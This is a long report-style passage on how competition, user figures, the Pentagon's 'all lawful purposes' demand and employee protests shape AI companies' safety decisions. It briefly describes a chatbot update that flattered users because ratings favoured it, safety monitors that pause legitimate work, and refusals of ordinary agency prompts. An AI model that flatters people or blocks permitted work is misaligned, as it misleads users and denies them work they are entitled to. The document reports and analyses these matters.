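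Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also puts the replacement's price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. The new model beat the older one by 5.2 points on a test of long professional tasks, and each run cost less than a third as much. A business that waited therefore went without a modest upgrade for seven weeks and then got a better one. Delay would be harder to accept for a company with no recent model on sale, or with a rival far ahead. Anthropic did release Fable 5.2 during those seven weeks, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra.

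Stricter safeguards also caused problems for customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users could review a paused action and continue, but if a business had built Astra into its own software, the task would stop. The cautious release did, however, give some business customers an advantage. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

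There is little direct evidence of how business customers felt about the slower pace. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow AI development had alarmed some startups. A startup that plans its product around a forthcoming model has good reason to worry. But alarm among some startups is much less serious than the loss of a large customer, and the pledges concerned the general pace of development more than any single launch.

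Revenue is a rough, indirect measure of whether the Astra slowdown drove customers away, and the results are mixed. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter that included the whole slowdown, so customers clearly did not leave in large numbers because of it. But OpenAI's growth stalled in the two months after the cancellation. Some customers may have held back spending until a better model arrived. Competition from Anthropic could also have caused the stall, and no published figures separate the two effects.

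### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic did not pause training in August. Days before OpenAI described its own training pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Six months earlier, Anthropic had changed its rules on when it would have to stop.

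In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The third version, published in February 2026, contained no promise to pause unilaterally. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead. He denied that Anthropic was giving in to market incentives and described the change as a practical response to political and scientific conditions.

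Competition was central to Anthropic's stated reasons. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It said that if it paused, it would also lose the chance to study the most advanced models and influence the rules for them. It added that governments had been slow to act, so a pause by one company would not lead to limits on the rest.

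The argument is persuasive if rivals really are close behind and would not pause too, but every leading company can make it about the others. It also allows a company to continue when pausing would be expensive, which is when a promise to pause matters most. According to Time, Anthropic still said it would delay a model if the company both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. A company in second place with an equally dangerous model would not meet the first condition. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

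OpenAI's August pause is some evidence against the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone. Its revenue kept growing even though its main competitor, Anthropic, publicly declined to pause. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and nobody has yet seen a leading company wait six months while its rivals sold better models. Freedman told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. Anthropic could also be right that its safeguards were already adequate, in which case it had no reason to pause.

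### Rivalry, user figures and sales targets

The evidence for each kind of pressure varies a good deal between these episodes.

| Decision | Fixed date | User figures | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Set before the tests | None reported | Suggested by the timing |
| Flattery update, April 2025 | None reported | Ratings and daily return favoured launch | None reported |
| GPT-4o's return, August 2025 | None | Complaints and cancelled subscriptions | None reported |
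| "Code Orange", October 2025 | Year-end deadline for the target | 5% more daily users | Turley's stated reason |
| Anthropic's new framework, February 2026 | None reported | None reported | Central to the stated reasons |

The table has no column for sales targets because no source describes one in any of these decisions. One reason is that consumers subscribe to ChatGPT without speaking to a salesperson, so nobody earns a commission when the chatbot becomes more agreeable. Another may be that Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed executives, safety engineers and researchers, who would know about a test result but might not know what a sales manager had promised a bank. Business customers now supply half of OpenAI's revenue, so a similar investigation today would need to include the people who sell to them.

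Showing that rivalry affected a particular decision is harder than alleging it. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks, Altman sent employees a "code red" memo telling them to focus on improving ChatGPT. Schmitter (2025), in *OpenAI Declared Code Red. That’s Everybody’s Problem*, concluded that OpenAI had compromised safety by rushing out its next model, GPT-5.2. Schmitter identifies no test that OpenAI shortened or warning that it overruled, so the article establishes only that the company felt threatened.

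The evidence is strongest for user figures, because OpenAI admitted that they decided the April launch. They would probably have decided it even without a strong competitor, since the product team had been tracking daily use from early 2023, when ChatGPT had the market largely to itself. By October 2025 the two pressures had merged. Turley gave competition as the reason for urgency, and the memo turned it into a target for new users by a certain date. Without thinking about Google, an engineer who later chose between two versions of the chatbot could have favoured the one that people returned to more often.

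## What happened when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful purposes"?

In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude for anything the law allows. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic, whereas banks and law firms that disliked the company's data-retention rule could only take their own business elsewhere. Two lawsuits then made emails, deadlines and an internal memo public, so outsiders can follow this negotiation more closely than almost any other between an AI company and a customer.

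### The terms of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same limit that summer. Each company could earn much less than that.

The best account of Anthropic's terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which seems to go beyond the exceptions Anthropic had announced for government agencies in 2024.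 The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Once it had handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If officers had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a contractor or news reports.

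At the time, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The one complaint that government lawyers later cited repeatedly came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

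### From negotiation to ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was the one supplier that resisted.

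Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. They exchanged draft clauses, and Judge Lin described the tone as respectful. Her account mentions no salespeople. The Pentagon was an important enough customer to deal directly with Amodei, and Anthropic's head of policy joined him for the decisive meeting.

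Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Neither side has published the remark to Palantir, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was objecting or just asking.

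Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might be sabotaged or manipulated. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

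Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

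Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is surprising because the Pentagon had just described the company as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. It suggests that the Pentagon still saw the designation at least partly as a way to get better terms.

### The case for the Pentagon

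The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the limits, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company". If every supplier could add its own ethical limits, the government might be able to do something under one contract but not under another, for reasons no legislature had approved.

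A more practical difficulty is that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" lack precise boundaries, and soldiers may have to decide quickly whether a task falls inside them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. Judge Lin read the remark as an offer of flexibility, and Anthropic's defenders can do the same, but an exception that requires a phone call is of little use to a commander facing incoming missiles.

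The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, Anthropic's limits prevented no harm and created uncertainty about all other uses.

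Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, made a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that is harder to answer. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier selling the military a system it depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it. This supports ending the contract, which Anthropic had already offered to help with, but it doesn't explain why the government needed to punish Anthropic's other customers.

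### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so this was a claim about its own product, much like a manufacturer's refusal to certify a part for a temperature at which it may crack. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on knowledge of how the models fail and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

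Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date. Amodei wrote that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold the location records, purchases and public posts of millions of people. Until recently it lacked the staff to combine them into a profile of each person, and this shortage protected privacy without any statute. An AI model can do that work, so a promise to obey the law would permit surveillance that legislators never considered.

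Amodei also said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit its technology case by case. For two years, the limits had been written into terms that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted.

The reliability argument gets weaker as models improve, and the Pentagon can test models for itself. The surveillance argument doesn't have that problem, but it relies on a company to fill a gap that Congress has left. Anthropic could fairly reply that it was deciding only what it would sell. The Pentagon remained free to buy from others, as Hegseth himself had said.

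If the Pentagon had no interest in the two uses, as Parnell said, it could have accepted the limits and given up little, apart from arguments over borderline cases. But Anthropic would also have lost little by dropping the limits if the law already prohibited those uses as clearly as he suggested. The disagreement was therefore mostly about borderline cases and who would decide them. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, government lawyers decide, often in secret, and a court may never review their decisions.

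### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published part of the wording. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes. It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and required intelligence work to follow existing surveillance law. These clauses mostly repeat obligations the Pentagon already had. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so a weapon that satisfied the policy would also satisfy the contract. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, which would offer some protection if the Pentagon later relaxed them.

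After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the text within days. The new version said the system shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans, and specifically covered tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This adds a real restriction, because buying such data can be legal. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as a by-product of something else.

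In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. According to that report, the contract names two purposes that the system is not meant for and "should not" serve, mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

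| Terms | Limit on surveillance of Americans | Limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use", as Hegseth ordered | Existing law only | Existing law only |
| Anthropic's terms | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if legal |
| OpenAI, first version | Existing law, restated | Human control where law or policy requires it |
| OpenAI, amended | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Same as the first version |
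| Google, as reported | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |

Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons were clearly the strictest. OpenAI's amended clause on surveillance comes close to Anthropic's and may reach further in one respect, since it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance.

Contract wording is also only part of the protection. OpenAI kept its own safety filters running and provided its models through the cloud, so it can in principle refuse a request that the contract allows. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" mostly "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business Anthropic had lost, but his criticism has some merit. A filter usually can't detect whether a request to match two lists of names is meant to find a missing soldier or to track protesters. Anthropic's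 limits, however, depended entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word.

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. That court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

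Judge Lin gave a final ruling on 27 August. She struck down the designation under the first law, section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government had dropped its early claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Section 3252 also did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

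She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper hearing. Her evidence included the insults in the two posts, Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the fact that officials wrote their risk assessment after Hegseth had announced the result. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude.

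Four weeks later, the other court reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation. The act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority decided that this requires no bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic trains its own restrictions into each one.

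The majority's concern about future versions is reasonable, but it applies to any AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, a description that fits OpenAI's and Google's models equally well. Anthropic differed because it had said openly which uses it would not permit. By the majority's reasoning, a supplier that accepted every term but quietly trained its model to refuse certain tasks would be a greater risk, though much harder to identify.

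Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception. In her view, the act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing. The majority called the dispute contractual, pointing out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any Pentagon business and that the government acted only after the company rejected the clause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Judge Lin thought the refusal alone would not have provoked such a response, since the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years.

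The majority's explanation is more worrying for other AI companies. If Anthropic suffered for its publicity, they could protect themselves by negotiating quietly. That wouldn't help if Anthropic suffered for refusing a term, because they could then be punished just for keeping a safeguard.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won against one designation and remains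 subject to the other. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but civilian agencies may buy it, and contractors may use it for other customers.

### What the refusal cost

Federal agencies reacted to Trump's post within hours. Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off Claude or forbade its use. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, according to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed.

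Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made this estimate to persuade a judge, and nobody knows whether it was right because Judge Lin's March order prevented the worst of the restrictions from taking effect.

Anthropic's total revenue kept growing very fast. The full $200 million Pentagon agreement, spread over two years, equals only about 0.6% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. Government lawyers cited the company's rising valuation as a sign that it had not suffered much. Judge Lin answered that her order had protected it. Both points are partly right, because the designation that the appeals court left in force did not visibly slow Anthropic's growth, but Hegseth's much wider ban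 on commercial dealings was never tested.

The dispute also brought Anthropic new users. Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American App Store in the days after the ban, though the dispute was probably not the only cause, since Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier. Consumers supply only a small part of Anthropic's revenue. Goodwill from the refusal may have helped the company more in recruiting staff and reassuring cautious businesses, but no figures exist for either.

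Some of the government's own behaviour made refusing the Pentagon less damaging for Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and officials soon discussed working with the company on it. News reports cited by Judge Lin said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. A company can refuse a customer much more easily when no competitor can match its product.

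The losses have probably grown since the September ruling. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was speeding up its move to other suppliers. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require that, but a contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a defence project.

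OpenAI and Google gained access to work that Anthropic had been doing, including on classified systems. Neither has published what it earns from this work, but the original contract ceilings of $200 million would be tiny beside their total sales, so immediate revenue is a weak explanation for why they accepted the Pentagon's terms. More plausible reasons are future contracts, good relations with the administration and a sincere belief that elected governments should decide how the military uses AI.

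### A customer with the power to punish

A private customer that dislikes a safeguard can at most take its own spending elsewhere. Hegseth threatened much more than the loss of the Pentagon's contract. He proposed to cut Anthropic off from thousands of other companies or to take control of its terms by law. The government also writes and interprets the laws that "all lawful purposes" refers to, whereas a bank that asks for the same clause is still subject to regulators and police, who can investigate how it uses the model.

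The case is a poor guide to how AI companies respond to ordinary commercial pressure, because the revenue at stake in the contract was small and the possible punishment was enormous. It also doesn't show how sales staff behave, because executives handled the negotiation on both sides.

OpenAI accepted the same demand from the Pentagon at the same time, but it is a limited comparison because it signed just after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Its decision could reflect fear, agreement with the Pentagon or the chance to replace a rival. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, warned that the September ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors. Future suppliers may drop a limit before the government asks, which would leave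 no public dispute to study.

The case shows that a company can keep a written limit under extreme pressure if its chief executive is willing and most of its money comes from elsewhere. A startup that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon could hardly have done the same. But the limit did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with other models. Any protection Americans gained now depends largely on the wording OpenAI and Google negotiated.

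Anthropic's lesser-known concessions may be more typical of how customers change safety rules. The company had already loosened its terms for national security work before the dispute became public, and during the negotiations it offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Those offers got little attention, and few people would know about them without the lawsuits.

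## Do employee protests change which customers a company serves?

Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon himself, but executives at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted military customers, and some of their employees tried to make them stop. Employees can make a contract harder to keep by resigning, refusing to work on it or talking to reporters, so they counter pressure from the sales team. Since 2018, their protests have ended one important contract at Google and may have helped to end part of another at Microsoft. The companies have kept most of the other customers that employees objected to.

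### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help select targets. Google joined in 2017, and its role became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the contract in April, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a survey of such campaigns. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google said it would let the contract expire the following March.

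Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that her sales team expected much more. In September 2017, Aileen Black, a member of the defence sales team, told colleagues that Google would get $15 million over 18 months and that she expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. She linked the programme to JEDI, a planned Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

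These emails are unusually direct evidence of how a sales team values a controversial customer. Black valued Maven mostly for the business it could lead to, which a manager looking only at the first contract would have missed. Her forecast may have been too optimistic, since salespeople have a reason to make a deal sound large, and Google might not have received the whole budget.

The published emails are mostly about money and publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud unit's chief scientist, warned that the story would be "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect Google's image as a maker of humane AI. Black expected the news to leak and suggested announcing it first, but Google did not. Its contract was through another company, ECS Federal, and its terms barred either side from issuing a press release on its own.

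Google published its AI Principles the same month it gave up Maven, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The protest also led Google to give up business beyond Maven. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying that the work might not fit the principles and that Google lacked some of the required certifications.

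Maven continued without Google. The Intercept (2019) reported that another supplier was taking over and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the replacement. Google never promised to stay out of defence work altogether. It later won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web.

In February 2025, Google removed the public pledge on weapons and surveillance that its employees had won less than seven years earlier, and they had no power to stop management from doing so. Google cited worldwide competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. No one has shown that a particular customer asked for the change, but it removed an obstacle to military sales.

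### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Israel's government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that press reports valued at about $1.2 billion in total. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

Employees who wanted Google to end the contract held sit-ins at its offices in April 2024, but the contract continued. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) cites a CNN report in which the organisers said Google had fired 50 people. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

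Several factors could explain the different outcome. Google could leave Maven by not renewing a short contract, but leaving Nimbus early might have meant breaking one. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes a belief that Google and Amazon accepted terms that make it difficult for them to cancel. Nimbus was also worth far more than Maven at the start. Finally, an employer can more easily justify firing people for occupying an office than for signing a letter.

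### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped supplying some services to an Israeli military unit, after months of staff protest and a newspaper investigation. The protesters called their campaign "No Azure for Apartheid", after Microsoft's cloud service, and wanted the company to end its contracts with Israel's defence ministry.

In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft published the results of a review of its work with Israel's Ministry of Defense. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). Protesters disrupted Microsoft's developer conference the same month, but the company did not announce any change to its contracts with the ministry.

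On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft announced a new review nine days later. By 25 September, it had found evidence for parts of the report and disabled certain storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft president Brad Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy promises to customers prevented it from accessing.

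Press coverage probably mattered more than the employee protests. Under pressure from employees, Microsoft carried out a review that cleared the customer, and it reopened the question only when a newspaper made what the company called "additional and precise allegations". The review's May finding would probably have stood if the article had not appeared. Even if employees had not protested, Microsoft would still have had to answer the specific charge that a customer was breaking Microsoft's rules on servers in Europe, where privacy law is strict.

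Employees still helped to bring about the first review, and their protests made the article harder to ignore. Globes reported that protesters got into Smith's office in August and that Microsoft then fired two employees. Leaked Microsoft documents were part of the evidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). If employees leaked them, the leaks probably had more effect than the protests.

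Microsoft was also enforcing its existing standard terms, which prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so executives could withdraw the services without criticising Israel's government or accepting the protesters' wider demand. The defence ministry remained a customer. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers had looked at the data, so they could not say what the ministry had stored.

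Microsoft's later investigation also examined the sales department responsible for the defence ministry, Globes reported in May 2026. Investigators questioned Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, over a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters. Haimovich, who was known for selling to government, then left, as did several managers responsible for governance. Globes relied partly on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. If the account is right, headquarters had relied on the people selling to the ministry to tell it how the ministry used the product.

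Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes expected both sides to continue on a smaller scale. Military units had already moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, so Microsoft had less business to lose by being strict.

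### The letters over the Pentagon in 2026

While Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon in February 2026, employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

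OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, then amended it within days to restrict domestic surveillance. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes criticism from employees, from outside experts and from consumers, some of whom appeared to be switching to Claude. OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Altman announced the new terms in a memo to staff and admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed".

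OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer but amended the terms of their deal. Employees probably influenced the amendment, but nobody can separate their effect from that of lost users and bad publicity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over how the company had handled the deal. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported this on 8 March, five days after news of the amendment, so her resignation probably did not cause it.

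In late April, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, but they did not get what they asked for. About two fifths worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud unit, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). The opposition therefore included staff in the unit that sells cloud services to governments, though the count does not show how many signatories worked in sales.

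Google signed the agreement within days. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. One researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* adds that Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, which may also have made employees less likely to notice it.

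Several researchers at Google DeepMind then left. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and had resigned by July. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them. The agreement remained in place, and Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns.

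Liguori did apparently make progress on another issue. She published her employment contract, which banned her from disparaging DeepMind for life, and according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company is now considering changes to such clauses. Unlike dropping a customer, changing them would cost Google no revenue.

### Immigration enforcement

Employees also objected to two US agencies that carry out deportations, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In January 2026, federal agents killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026) reported that more than 450 workers from companies including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had asked their chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE.

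At Google, more than 900 employees had signed a separate petition by 6 February to cut ties with the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE and CBP. Google declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). The signatories also wanted an unfiltered company meeting about these contracts, as HCAMag's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company’s links to ICE* reported. A company can hold such a meeting without losing a customer, and employees can hardly judge the contracts without knowing what their employer sells.

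In 2018, Salesforce employees asked their chief executive, Marc Benioff, to "re-examine" a contract with CBP (Kastrenakes, *Salesforce employees ask CEO to ‘re-examine’ contract with border protection agency*). More than 1,400 employees later asked him to rule out business with ICE, after reports that the company was pitching its technology to the agency. The earlier protest evidently had not stopped Salesforce from seeking immigration enforcement business.

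The French technology company Capgemini announced it would sell its American subsidiary, which had an ICE contract. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reported this alongside the staff protests but did not establish that employees caused the decision. Selling the subsidiary would leave the contract in place under a new owner.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Protest | Demand | Signatories | Value | Management's response | Later position |
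|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | End the contract | About 3,000 | $15 million at first; sales team expected growth | Did not renew | Larger Pentagon contracts by 2026 |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract | Sit-ins, not a letter | About $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Fired about 50 people | Contract continues |
| Microsoft, Israel, 2025 | End defence contracts | No reliable count | Not published | Cut off some services | Ministry still a customer |
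| Google, immigration, 2026 | End ties with the department | Over 1,000 | Not published | Declined to comment | Less than a year old |
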